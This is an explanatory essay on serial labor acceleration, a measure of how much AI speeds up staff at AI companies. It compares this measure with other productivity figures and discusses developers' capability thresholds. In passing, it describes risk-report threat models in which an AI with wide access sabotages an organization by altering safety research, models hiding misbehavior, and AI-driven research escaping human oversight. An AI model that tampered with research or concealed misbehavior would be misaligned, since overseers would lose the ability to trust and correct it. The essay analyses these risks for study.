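# Serial labor acceleration as a threshold for AI-driven research: what it measures and how it is estimated

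## Why does it matter how much AI speeds up AI research?

Companies that build the most capable AI systems use those systems to help build the next ones. Serial labor acceleration is one way to measure that help. It is how many times faster a company's staff would have to work without any AI to be as productive as they are now with it. This is different from how fast the AI itself works. A model may write a program in a hundredth of the time a person needs and still make the staff only slightly more productive, if writing programs wasn't what limited their progress.

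### What goes into AI research

AI research and development (AI R&D) is a cycle. Someone has an idea, such as a better training method or a possible reason why a model fails at some task. Someone designs an experiment to test it, which mostly means writing and debugging code and assembling datasets. The experiment runs on one or more machines while someone watches for crashes. People then read the results and decide what to try next. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) divides the work into roughly these stages. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) divides it by job instead. Research engineers do most of the coding, debugging and monitoring, while research scientists form hypotheses, try to explain unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve computing power.

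This cycle has two inputs, labor and compute. Labor is the work of researchers and engineers, and now also of the AI systems beside them. Compute is computing power. The final training run that produces a finished model uses a lot of it, and so does testing the ideas that go into that run. The compute used for testing is called experiment compute. AI adds much more to labor than to compute. A company with a good coding model gets more labor almost at once, but it doesn't get more chips. It may even have fewer to spare, since AI systems that do research also run on chips. Anthropic observes in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that writing the code and running the experiment now take almost no human time, though they still use compute.

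AI has also not moved into every stage at the same rate. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asks each new model to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about fifty-two-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Results were more mixed for judgment about what to do next. Anthropic's staff found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a detour, and showed models the work up to that point. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared each model's proposed next step with the human's. Mythos Preview's step was judged better 64% of the time, but Anthropic had chosen those moments because the human left room for improvement. In 127 other moments, where the human's move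 was already strong, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time.

### The feedback loop

The worry about AI improving AI goes back to at least 1964, when I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, wrote that the first machine smarter than a human would set off an "intelligence explosion". In the present-day version of the argument, the process can start before such a machine exists. An AI system takes over some research work, so a company gets through more ideas each month. Some of those ideas are improvements, so the next model arrives sooner or is better. That model takes over more of the work, including parts its predecessor could not do, and research speeds up again. Late in this process, Chan and colleagues picture many copies of an automated researcher working in parallel and around the clock, for as long as there is compute to run them.

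The loop may not accelerate, and Toner and colleagues describe several ways it could go. In the explosive case, the boost from AI grows from perhaps 20% to tenfold, then a hundredfold, and each bottleneck is overcome soon after it appears. The loop could also fizzle, with AI doing more and more of the research but each round yielding too little to drive the next, so that capabilities level off.

Alternatively, some activities may resist automation and limit how fast research can go overall. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s* and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole goes faster by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). Speeding up 60% of the work tenfold makes the whole about 2.2 times faster. Even if that 60% became instantaneous, the whole would be only 2.5 times faster, because the other 40% would still take as long as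 before. Anthropic has already seen a mild case of this: as its engineers produced more code, human review became the new bottleneck. The work may also keep changing, with people repeatedly finding that progress needs some new contribution that AI cannot yet make, in which case research could go very fast with humans still central to it.

A faster cycle would bring both the benefits and the dangers of AI sooner, but safety work and oversight may not keep up. Chan and colleagues point out that safety is harder to measure than capability, in part because a model may hide its misbehavior, so it is hard to know whether safety is improving. They use the term "oversight gap" for the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation could widen the gap by creating more experiments, code and decisions to check each week while leaving fewer people who know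 the systems well enough to check them. It could also narrow the gap, since AI systems leave extensive logs, can monitor other AI systems continuously, and free up researchers' time for review. But Chan and colleagues concede that researchers could use that time to advance capabilities instead, and competition between companies encourages them to do so.

Regulators and legislatures do not work faster just because an AI company does. They may not even know that they need to. Toner and colleagues warn that a company's best internal systems could become much more capable than the ones it releases, so an enormous acceleration might be under way with few visible effects.

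### What developers have committed to

Frontier developers, the companies working on the most capable models, have responded to these worries with written commitments. They typically publish a safety policy that sets out how they will manage risks as their models improve. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated such a policy in 2025, mostly without being legally required to. Anthropic's policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from September 2023.

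These policies rely on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer must provide further safeguards or further justification. In early February 2026, for example, if a model crossed a certain threshold for AI research, Anthropic had to identify the most pressing risks of the model pursuing goals it should not have, and explain how the company had dealt with them. Anthropic determined that its then-new Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold. It added that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like.

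Outsiders learn where a developer stands mainly from two kinds of document, system cards and risk reports. A system card comes out with a new model and gives the results of tests on it. Anthropic's risk reports come out every three to six months and cover all of its models, including those it runs only internally, along with the safeguards around them and how large it judges each risk to be. System cards can update those judgments between reports. For example, Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on how that model changes the analysis in the latest risk report.

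The first of these reports, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February, contains two "autonomy" threat models, or accounts of how harm might come about. Autonomy threat model 1 is sabotage, in which an AI system with wide access inside an organization tampers with the organization's systems or decisions, perhaps by altering the results of safety research. (The August 2026 edition gives this threat model a broader title, "Misalignment in High-Stakes Settings".) Serial labor acceleration bears on autonomy threat model 2, which is automated R&D. Automated R&D could cause harm even if the AI doesn't misbehave, because research in some field could go so fast that one country or group gains a lead large enough to upset the balance of power. If the AI systems doing the research also had dangerous goals, Anthropic thinks the harm could extend to humanity losing control over civilization. If the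 field is AI itself, the acceleration also brings a very broad set of other risks.

Threat model 2 therefore covers more than AI research. Anthropic lists "energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself" as example fields. It looks at AI research first because it understands that field best, and treats it as an early proxy for the others. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, points out in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic relied on this proxy when it inferred a very low risk of Opus 4.6 automating any kind of R&D from the claim that the model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.

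That inference is reasonable if AI research is among the first fields that models master, which seems likely given how hard the companies work at it. But the tests it relies on were becoming less useful. Anthropic had set 0.6 on one internal suite of research tasks as the score below which it could rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. METR notes that most of the autonomy evaluations had saturated, meaning that models score so near the top that the results are no longer very informative. A developer whose tests have saturated has to look at what its models do for its staff.

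### Why a partial speed-up already matters

Anthropic's case in February rested on its models being far from able to automate research fully. But full automation may come with little warning. Toner and colleagues order research tasks from engineering through experiments and ideas up to strategy, and they caution that evidence about the highest tasks may not appear until shortly before AI can do everything. A speed-up from automating the lower tasks can show much earlier, and it also helps a company automate the higher ones sooner.

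Anthropic argues that even if Claude never learns to judge which problems are worth working on, each researcher now directs far more work than before, and that this alone implies compounding acceleration. Amdahl's law gives some reason to doubt that the acceleration would compound. If AI cannot supply human judgment, the time people spend on it limits the total speedup, unless they can keep cutting the time they spend on each decision. But even if that limit were several times the old pace, overseers would have much less time than they have had so far.

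Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), describes the most acute danger as a year in which automated research brings an "effective scaleup" of between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold. This is roughly the gain a company would otherwise get from multiplying its training compute by that much. A doubling of the pace of progress, the level set in Anthropic's policy, would serve as a potential early warning. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic believed that AI was already speeding up progress but had not yet doubled its pace.

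Informed people disagree widely about how large the speed-up will become. Bengio and colleagues, who had guidance from more than 100 experts, consider it plausible that progress between now and 2030 slows or plateaus, continues at its current rate, or accelerates dramatically, for instance because AI begins to speed up AI research. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* mentions one estimate, from interviews with AI researchers, that the pace of progress could jump by a factor of two to 20, and another of a thousandfold leap in capabilities over a single year. These estimates are hard to compare because the first describes a change in the rate of progress and the second describes the total gain over a year.

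More evidence may not settle disagreements about how fast AI will progress. *When AI Builds AI* came out of a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025. Participants with strong views tended to fall into two camps, and each could explain away evidence against its position. If those who expected slow progress pointed out how badly current models handled a mouse and keyboard, the other camp could blame the software tools and predict that models would soon catch up. When those who expected fast progress cited the growing share of tasks that AI could do, skeptics replied that those tasks were unusually easy to specify and check, so rapid progress on them only meant reaching the next obstacle sooner. Toner and colleagues conclude that it may be difficult to detect an intelligence explosion in advance, or to rule one out. They are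 right to still want companies to collect and share better indicators, because people who disagree about future progress could agree on how much AI helps today, and repeated measurements would at least show which camp's expectations fit the evidence less well.

### Four times more productive at what?

Even today's figure is hard to pin down. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing around four times as much output with Mythos Preview as without any AI models. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. But suppose four is right, and someone at the company summarizes it as "AI makes us four times more productive".

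A company's claim that AI has made its work four times as fast could mean that last week's work would have taken four weeks without AI. It could also mean that staff produce four times as much as before, including work nobody would otherwise have done. For example, in April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for a class of software errors. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years, and probably no person would have done it. Or the claim could mean that the company would do equally well without AI if its staff worked four times as fast. That is different from having four times as many staff, because large teams have to coordinate and some work has to be done one step at a time. The most ambitious reading is that AI itself is improving four times as fast, which would also require experiments, and the compute to run them, to keep up.

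The February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy contained this ambiguity. It described AI doubling the rate of progress, and readers noticed that this could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers are twice as productive. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant capabilities, whereas the employees it polled in March had estimated their own output.

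## What does serial labor acceleration measure?

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (April 2026), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt offered one precise reading of Anthropic's fourfold figure. He imagines a company that can either keep its current AI tools or give up AI, keeping at most the systems of 2020, and have every employee work X hours for each hour that passes, without burning out or getting less done per hour. The company's serial labor acceleration is the X at which it would be indifferent between the two options.

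X is the value at which a company's managers would have no preference between the offer and their AI tools. At X = 1.1, the staff would gain about four hours in a forty-hour week, and a company that relies heavily on AI would probably keep its tools. At X = 50, it would be foolish to refuse the offer, so X lies somewhere in between. Nobody can make this offer in practice, so any figure for X is a judgment, however much data goes into it.

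The speed-up applies to everything the staff do, including meetings, thinking and writing. A tool that only helps with coding is compared with a speed-up of the whole working day, so X can be far lower than the gains people notice on single tasks. The baseline is having no AI. If a company's X was 1.5 with last year's model and is 1.8 with a new one, staff are only 1.2 times as productive with the new model as with the old one. Greenblatt bases the choice only on productivity and leaves out safety concerns, such as a company preferring fast humans because it worries that its AI systems will tamper with its research.

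The computers do not speed up, so a one-day experiment still takes a day, which would feel like four days to staff working at four times the normal speed. According to Greenblatt, research would go four times as fast only if experiment compute also increased fourfold.

The measure is called "serial" because some research steps must happen in order. For example, a researcher has to read a result and think of an explanation before designing the next test. Faster staff finish the whole sequence sooner, whereas extra staff mostly add more sequences in parallel. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that two research teams may do the same work twice. Unlike a second harvest, a second copy of a discovery adds almost no value. A single team working at double speed avoids this duplication because it knows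 what it has already found.

### A fast AI can be a small help

The definition doesn't include the speed of the AI itself. Suppose an engineer spends eight hours of a forty-hour week writing code, and an AI can write the same code a hundred times as fast, in about five minutes. The engineer also spends three hours explaining the task and checking the result, so the week's work takes about 35 hours. If the engineer fills the spare time with equally useful work, the acceleration is about 1.14.

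A slow AI can be worth more than that. If an agent takes two days to do a job that would take the engineer one, but works unattended and gets it right, the engineer still gains a day.

In a note published by METR, Kwa (2026) finds a similar gap in a model where researchers can move their time to whatever is most useful. Kwa uses the term "researcher uplift" for serial labor acceleration applied to researchers. If researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and extra code is a poor substitute for their other work, coding 23 times as fast makes them 2.75 times as productive overall. If code is an even poorer substitute, coding 114 times as fast makes them only 2.56 times as productive. Past a certain point, faster coding adds little to overall productivity because researchers already spend nearly all their time on other work.

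### Where the idea came from

Greenblatt was already using a version of the measure in 2024, in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*. He wanted a way to refer to levels of AI capability when discussing the risks of misaligned AI. A "3x AI", for example, would help an AI company make more powerful AIs as much as if its employees worked three times as fast as they could with the AI publicly available in January 2023. The definition assumed that the company could spend as much on running the AI as on salaries, and that it had a reasonable time, perhaps six months, to fit the AI into its work.

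This earlier version measures a model by what a company could get out of it after learning to use it, whereas the 2026 version measures what a company is getting now. A company that used a 3x AI badly would have a serial labor acceleration well below three.

Greenblatt considered using the overall pace of AI progress instead, but decided against it because the pace also depends on how much compute limits research and how much progress comes from adding hardware. People can disagree about both while agreeing about what a model can do.

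He also guessed what the levels would look like. A 3x AI would feel about as smart as a weak junior engineer, though far more knowledgeable, faster and more persistent, and could perhaps handle tasks that take a person four hours. A 10x AI would feel like a median engineer at a top AI company. In Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), from the start of April, Greenblatt estimated that Anthropic's best internal model did better than a randomly chosen engineer about half the time on five-hour engineering tasks at the company, but that it sped up engineering by a factor of only about 1.6. The guesses don't cover quite the same tasks, and he had marked the four hours as very uncertain, but it looks as though a model can reach a given level of skill and speed people up much less than he had expected.

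### The slow corporations

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Greenblatt and Lifland asked how much faster AI algorithms would improve once AI systems did all the research. Many people doubt that the speed-up would be large, because experiments need compute and compute would not grow to match. Greenblatt and Lifland tried to test that intuition by considering the opposite case, a company whose researchers are slower than today's. They described three imaginary companies, whose compute they counted in H100s, an Nvidia chip used for AI.

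| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a frontier company | Similar to today's frontier companies after rapid hiring | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute (H100-years) | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

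AutomatedCorp's fifty years are really one calendar year, as experienced by AI researchers who work fifty times as fast as people. This is also why it seems to have so few chips. It has the same 10 million as NormalCorp, but spread over fifty times as much working time they come to 200,000. The same thing would happen on a smaller scale in the April thought experiment, where staff who work four times as fast have a quarter as much compute for each hour they work. (The fifty years shouldn't be taken too literally. AutomatedCorp could not really do a training run lasting five of them unless it could spread the run over many more chips and finish it in a tenth of a calendar year.)

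Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves in its week. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as big, so he expects it to multiply algorithmic progress by at least ten, with a best guess of twenty. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be severely hampered but AutomatedCorp would gain little has to explain why human working speed is special.

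The number of staff falls only fivefold going down to SlowCorp but rises fiftyfold going up to AutomatedCorp. Greenblatt and Lifland chose these numbers because extra people help less as a company grows. Their figures roughly match raising the number of staff to the power 0.7 for the smaller companies and 0.3 for the larger ones, and both 5^0.7 and 50^0.3 are about three. One commenter on *Slow corporations* still thought a tenfold figure was more likely than a twentyfold one, since a thousand research groups might find the same twenty insights fifty times over. Someone pointed out in reply that even with a pessimistic exponent of 0.4, fifty times the workers would be equivalent to about a fivefold increase in speed. AutomatedCorp's researchers are also fifty times faster, so most of its advantage in labor comes from serial speed.

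The steps down and up may not be alike. A farm with a hundredth of its usual water loses most of its wheat, but a hundred times the water adds little. AI companies may likewise have balanced their spending on labor and compute, so that losing labor would slow research more than gaining labor would speed it up. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this matters much, because compute for AI research had already grown more than ten-million-fold in twelve years without labor or compute becoming the only input that mattered.

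Another commenter objected that this growth was gradual and the field adapted to it. SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips per researcher and could not finish an ordinary large training run in its week. Some of its trouble would come from using methods designed for a different balance of labor and compute, so speeding up the researchers would not produce a gain of the same size. I think this is a good objection to the tenfold figure. The basic point still holds, because a SlowCorp that had adapted would probably still be much slower than NormalCorp, but it is hard to guess by how much.

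The objection also applies to the April definition. A company that lost its AI tools overnight and got faster staff would have the wrong habits and software for a while. If the staff got no time to reorganize, the company would demand a higher X to make up for the disruption. Greenblatt gave the AI about six months to settle in in the 2024 version, but neither version specifies how long the faster staff get to adjust.

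### What the definition leaves open

The choice of baseline is probably the smallest problem with the measure. Greenblatt's versions allow no AI, the AI of 2020, or the AI of January 2023, when ChatGPT was about two months old. If the 2023 tools made staff 5% more productive, a company with an acceleration of 2 against no AI would have about 1.9 against those tools. Keeping the baseline fixed matters more. For a related definition, which compares AI with top human experts, Greenblatt also limited the experts to January 2023 tools. Otherwise an expert might leave all the work to a modern AI, and the definition would compare the AI with itself.

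It is less clear whose labor counts. In the main text of the April post, the fast workers are the "technical employees", but in its appendix they are everyone at the company. In Kwa's note, they are only the researchers. Kwa argues that it would make little difference if engineers who build research infrastructure gained more than researchers did, but that Anthropic's research acceleration would be lower if the gains were concentrated in non-research jobs. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft of the note, thought that the choice of population was a bigger problem than Kwa acknowledged.

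One reader of Redwood Research's April post commented, "Define 'productive'." The word could refer to progress in AI research or to everything the company produces, including revenue. If it means research progress, speeding up the sales team as well as the researchers adds little, so it hardly matters whether the thought experiment includes the sales team. If it means everything the company produces, including them could matter a lot. The 2024 version counted only usefulness for making more powerful AIs, which is also the sensible reading for anyone who wants to know how close AI is to driving its own development.

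A commenter on *A breakdown of AI capability levels* raised a harder problem. Companies use existing models to generate training data for new ones and to grade the new models' answers. The commenter asked whether a company could have built its latest reasoning models without this, even with employees who thought twice as fast. If the training method wouldn't have worked at all, the older model used in the training had arguably already more than doubled AI research labor, though hardly anyone would have described it that way.

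Greenblatt replied that he meant AI speeding up work that employees might do or would typically do. Generating training data counts when employees would otherwise have done it. But reinforcement learning always involves an AI generating data, because the model makes many attempts and training strengthens the successful ones, and he didn't want to count all of that. He admitted that this made the definition less precise. He suggested a simpler near-term alternative that counts only research engineering, which controlled trials could in principle measure, though he thought it would be less meaningful in the longer run.

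The commenter then raised the opposite concern, that an AI might be mediocre at the work people usually do but so good at mass-producing training environments that it set off an intelligence explosion while its acceleration, under the revised definition, stayed below two. The commenter thought this unlikely in the short term and accepted the revised definition as probably reasonable for now. Someone suggested in reply that the threshold should be met if AI doubled the labor that humans would otherwise do, or if AI progress as a whole became more than 1.5 times as fast. This would cover the dangerous case, but it would also make the threshold depend on compute and hardware again, which Greenblatt had tried to avoid.

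Another reader of the April post objected that even very fast humans would not do the same work as people with AI. Writing code by hand would still take more of their time than having an AI write it, so they would write less code and do more of other things. Greenblatt had partly addressed this slightly earlier, in *My picture of the present in AI*. He notes that people with AI tools shift toward tasks where the tools help most, some of them not very valuable, and toward tasks they lack the skills to do alone. He therefore asks how much faster people would have to be before they would give up the tools, and thinks it is a mistake to ask how long their current work would take without AI.

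I think that answers the objection as far as the definition goes, since the fast company only has to be as productive as the one with AI and can do different work. But allowing different work makes X hard to estimate. To answer honestly, an employee has to imagine what the company would have worked on without AI, and then decide how much that work would have been worth.

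## How does it differ from other productivity figures?

Serial labor acceleration is hard for an employee to estimate, so people usually report something easier, such as how long last week's work would have taken without AI, or how much of the code an AI wrote. These figures can be accurate and still differ greatly from serial labor acceleration.

Four other productivity figures are common. Current-work acceleration is how many times longer a company's actual work last week would have taken without AI. The speed-up on the old mix of tasks is how many times faster staff can now do the mix of tasks they did before they had AI. The share of work done by AI is a percentage, most often of lines of code. Parallel labor acceleration is the factor by which a company would have to multiply its staff to be as productive without AI as it is now, if the new hires were as skilled as current employees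 and knew the company as well.

### One researcher's week

For example, suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week and, before AI, spent 20 hours coding and 20 on other work, such as reading, meetings and interpreting results. AI then makes coding eight times faster, so an hour of coding, including time spent directing the AI and checking its work, yields as much code as eight hours did before. This example assumes that AI doesn't help with the other work, that the new code is as useful per line as the old, and that the researcher still spends 20 hours on each kind of work.

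The old mix of tasks now takes 2.5 hours of coding and 20 hours of other work. That is 22.5 hours instead of 40, so the researcher does it 1.8 times faster.

Last week's actual work included 20 hours of coding with AI, which would have taken 160 hours by hand. With the 20 hours of other work, the whole week's work would have taken 180 hours without AI, 4.5 times as long as it did.

Serial labor acceleration depends on how much the extra code adds to research output. One standard way to estimate this is the Cobb-Douglas formula, which raises each input to a power and multiplies the results. If coding and other work matter equally, both powers are 0.5 and research output is √(code × other work). Eight times as much code with the same other work then gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times the output.

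A researcher without AI who worked 2.8 times as fast would do about 113 hours' worth of work in the week, about 57 of coding and 57 of other work. Under the formula, that is worth exactly as much as 160 hours of coding and 20 of other work, so the company would have no reason to prefer either week, despite the very different mix of work.

Cobb-Douglas also fits the assumption that the time split stays the same. Under this formula, 1% more code always raises output by the same percentage, so a researcher maximizing output keeps coding for half the week no matter how fast coding becomes. The example assumes that the researcher chooses hours this way and that experiment compute doesn't limit one version of the week more than the other. Kwa gets the same 2.8 from the same formula, and chose one half for coding because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. But his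 eight is the growth in total code output, which equals the speed-up per hour only if the hours spent coding don't change.

The figures are close together when AI helps a little and move apart as it improves:

| Speed-up of coding | Old mix of tasks | Serial labor acceleration | Current-work acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 5× | 1.7 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| 8× | 1.8 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
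| 20× | 1.9 | 4.5 | 10.5 |

Which figure a company reports hardly matters with a weak coding tool. With a very good one, staff appear less than twice as productive when measured on their old mix of work, but more than ten times as productive when measured on last week's work.

### Why the answer lies in between

Serial labor acceleration falls between 1.8 and 4.5, for a reason that doesn't depend on Cobb-Douglas. With AI, the researcher could do 1.8 times as much of the old mix of work. If the researcher does something else instead, that is presumably worth more, so the true gain is at least 1.8. A researcher without AI who was 4.5 times as fast could reproduce last week's work exactly, but would probably find something better to do than write 160 hours' worth of code by hand. A smaller speed-up would therefore be enough to match the week's value.

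METR (2026) sets out this ordering in a note, though economists have long known it from the study of price indices, and Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) give the mathematics in *Formal Uplift*. One of their definitions of the gain in value is how many times longer a person would need, at the old speeds, to achieve as much as they do now. For a single person, this is the same as serial labor acceleration. The proof assumes that people divide their time to get the most value from it, and that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much. METR warns that the order could reverse in practice, because people act on what they believe about AI's usefulness and may also spend time on a tool to learn it.

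The upper limit can be extremely loose. METR uses the name "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick. One of *Formal Uplift*'s two authors began building personal apps once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one on the first attempt. Each app would once have taken months, but he had never bothered before, which suggests they weren't worth much to him. Cunningham and Whitfill show that in such cases the time saved can exceed the value gained by any factor.

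A few such tasks can distort the figure for a whole week. In an example from METR (2026), someone spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. The rest of the week is unchanged, but current-work acceleration is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9. METR's early 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the source of this example, asked separately about speed and about the value of people's work. The median answer was a threefold gain in speed, but only a 1.4-fold to twofold gain in value, depending on the wording of the question. METR had expected an even bigger gap.

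Estimates from records of actual work have the same problem. METR (2026) used a language model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed, without AI, for the tasks in 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. The research group Epoch AI applied a similar method to the public code of OpenAI's Codex and found a small but growing share of days on which one contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work. Without AI, nobody could have done that much work in a day, but they might not have wanted to do it either. These are reasonable estimates of current-work acceleration for the tasks they cover, but serial labor acceleration is probably a good deal lower.

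The old mix of tasks has the opposite fault, because it leaves out useful work AI does that nobody did before. *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) compares this to an invention that turns lead into gold and cuts the price of gold by 99%. Hardly anyone was buying gold, so people's old shopping costs almost the same as before and the invention seems worthless. If they then start spending 1% of their income on gold goods, their new shopping would have cost about twice their income at the old prices, so the invention seems to have doubled their wealth. Neither estimate is right. Similarly, the 800 software fixes that Claude shipped at Anthropic in April count as four years of work in the new mix but as nothing in the old one.

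It can be hard to tell which mix a reported figure refers to. Anthropic's March poll, which produced the fourfold figure, was about output on the kinds of projects that employees would have been working on regardless, which sounds like the old mix. But a fourfold gain on the old mix would be remarkable, because by Amdahl's law AI would have to speed up more than three quarters of the work people used to do. METR guesses that people who answer Anthropic's surveys are thinking of the tasks they do now. Asking about kinds of projects wouldn't prevent this, since people can also shift toward the parts of a project that AI does well.

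### Bottlenecks and substitutes

The figure of 1.8 for the old mix is what Amdahl's law gives when half the work goes eight times faster. Readers of Greenblatt's April post disagreed about whether a company's gain would follow the same pattern. One commenter argued that a company's acceleration is not the average of its employees' accelerations. Suppose a team can write the code for 10 experiments a week, review the code for 15 and interpret the results of 20. It completes 10. If AI makes the coding four times as fast, the team can write code for 40 experiments but still review only 15, so it completes 15. The team is then only 1.5 times as fast, even if most of its staff are programmers who are four times as fast.

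The commenter thought that individuals misjudge their own weeks in the same way. People who have just got a new model tend to think of the tasks that used to take up their time and now go quickly, and haven't yet noticed which task is holding them up instead.

Someone replied that much of a company's work isn't a bottleneck in this strict sense. A company may have split its time evenly between two kinds of work because that was the best split at the old speeds, and not because every advance needs equal amounts of both. When one kind becomes cheap, a lot more of it can partly replace the other. A researcher who used to spend a day working out which of two designs was better can now have an AI build both, and test them. (This takes more experiment compute, so it is less help to a company that is short of chips.)

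In the worked example, the disagreement is over whether the answer is 1.8 or 2.8. If each result really needed code and other work in the old proportions, the researcher would have no use for eight times as much code. Coding would fall to about four and a half hours a week, the rest of the time would go to other work, and every measure of speed would come out at 1.8. The researcher still codes for half the week, which is evidence against this. Cunningham points out more generally that how well one kind of work replaces another can be inferred from time shares before and after AI, if people spend their time sensibly.

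Code review at Anthropic offers some support to both sides. Human review did become a bottleneck, as Amdahl's law would predict. Anthropic then had Claude review every proposed change as well, and found in a retrospective analysis that this would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. AI review can evidently do some of the work of human review, but it would have missed most of those bugs. Another commenter on the April post expected companies to move people toward whatever had become the bottleneck, but wasn't sure they could do this as fast as AI was changing.

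Easy substitution doesn't always mean that AI is worth more than it seems. It depends on whether the estimate starts from how people spent their time before AI or from how they spend it now. Cunningham works out the case of a fivefold speed-up on 10% of a person's time:

| How well the faster work replaces other work | If it took 10% of time before AI | If it takes 10% of time now |
|---|---|---|
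| Not at all (Amdahl's law) | 8.7% more output | 40% more output |
| Moderately (Cobb-Douglas) | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Easily | 40% | 8.7% |

When AI speeds up work that easily replaces other work, a person can gain a lot if that work took 10% of their week before AI, because they can now do far more of it. But if it takes 10% of their week now, they probably did very little of it before, when it was slow, and managed well enough without it. Cunningham guesses that the second case describes his own use of language models. They let him complete 16 hours of work in an eight-hour day, but mostly on tasks such as literature reviews and fact checking that he wouldn't otherwise have spent the time on, so he thinks his real gain is much less than a doubling.

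### The share of work done by AI

If AI writes every line of code in the worked example, it does 100% of the coding. Its share of all the work is 89% when measured by the hours the work would have taken by hand (160 out of 180), or 50% when measured by the hours the researcher spent. Serial labor acceleration in the example is 2.8, though a person told that AI does about 90% of the work might infer that people do a tenth of it and are therefore ten times as productive. The acceleration is lower because the researcher still spends 20 hours directing and checking the AI, and the code is worth less than the time it would have taken to write. Greenblatt, in the April post for Redwood Research, likewise considers AI doing 90% of the work far less useful than a tenfold serial labor acceleration.

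The share of code written by AI doesn't measure speed. If directing the AI took as long as writing the code by hand, AI could write 100% of the code and the acceleration would still be 1. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones models how AI affects research and finds that the effect depends on the share of research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. The percentage of code written by AI is at best a rough guide to the share of tasks.

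Even the percentage of code written by AI can be hard to establish. In late 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI was writing 90% of the code on many of the company's teams. According to Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, this was probably true of a minority of teams, and the average for code merged across the company was more like 50%. By May 2026 Anthropic put Claude's share of merged code at more than 80%. The people directing the AI can still become much more productive, even though that share cannot rise much further.

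Greenblatt also guessed, in a piece for Redwood Research, that engineers would be less than twice as productive when AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI lets people generate a lot of very low-value code. A reader objected that this could only be true if the quality of Anthropic's code had collapsed, since developers at good companies are responsible for what they submit. But code can be well written and still have little value. For example, a well-written dashboard that three people use once could pass review, even though nobody would have built it by hand.

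### More people or faster people

Serial and parallel labor acceleration account for the way AI changes what work a company does, because the imaginary company without AI can choose its own work. Current-work acceleration and the share of work done by AI do not, and one reader of Redwood Research's April post called them "relatively useless" for that reason. That is too harsh on current-work acceleration, which at least gives an upper limit.

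A parallel labor acceleration of ten is worth much less than a serial one of ten, though the parallel measure may seem more natural because using AI agents is somewhat like hiring many extra workers. Anthropic describes a parallel acceleration of ten when it writes that a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of a 1,000-person one, because each employee will have many agents working under them.

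Extra staff mostly add parallel lines of research rather than finish any one line sooner, and they also have to divide up the work and keep each other informed. Under the definition of parallel labor acceleration, new staff start with full knowledge of the company, so they don't need training, but they still need to be told about their colleagues' new findings.

Economists often represent this loss by raising the number of workers to a power below one. If the exponent is 0.7, doubling the staff is like making them 2^0.7, or 1.6, times as fast. The serial labor acceleration of 2.8 in the worked example, if it held for a whole company, would then equal about 4.4 times the staff, or about 13.5 times with an exponent of 0.4. Greenblatt has called 0.4 around the harshest penalty he has heard of, and believes it comes from studies of software engineering. Anthropic's tenfold company would have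 a serial labor acceleration of 5 at an exponent of 0.7 and only 2.5 at 0.4. A parallel figure is therefore a poor guide to serial labor acceleration unless it comes with an exponent.

People may not make this distinction when they estimate their own productivity. METR's survey asked respondents how long they would have needed to do equally valuable work without AI, and how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. METR expected larger answers to the question about copies, but the answers were not clearly larger. Respondents may have given the same rough impression both times. Or two or three copies of one person may be able to share a job without much loss, in which case the penalty would appear only when a whole company grows several times over.

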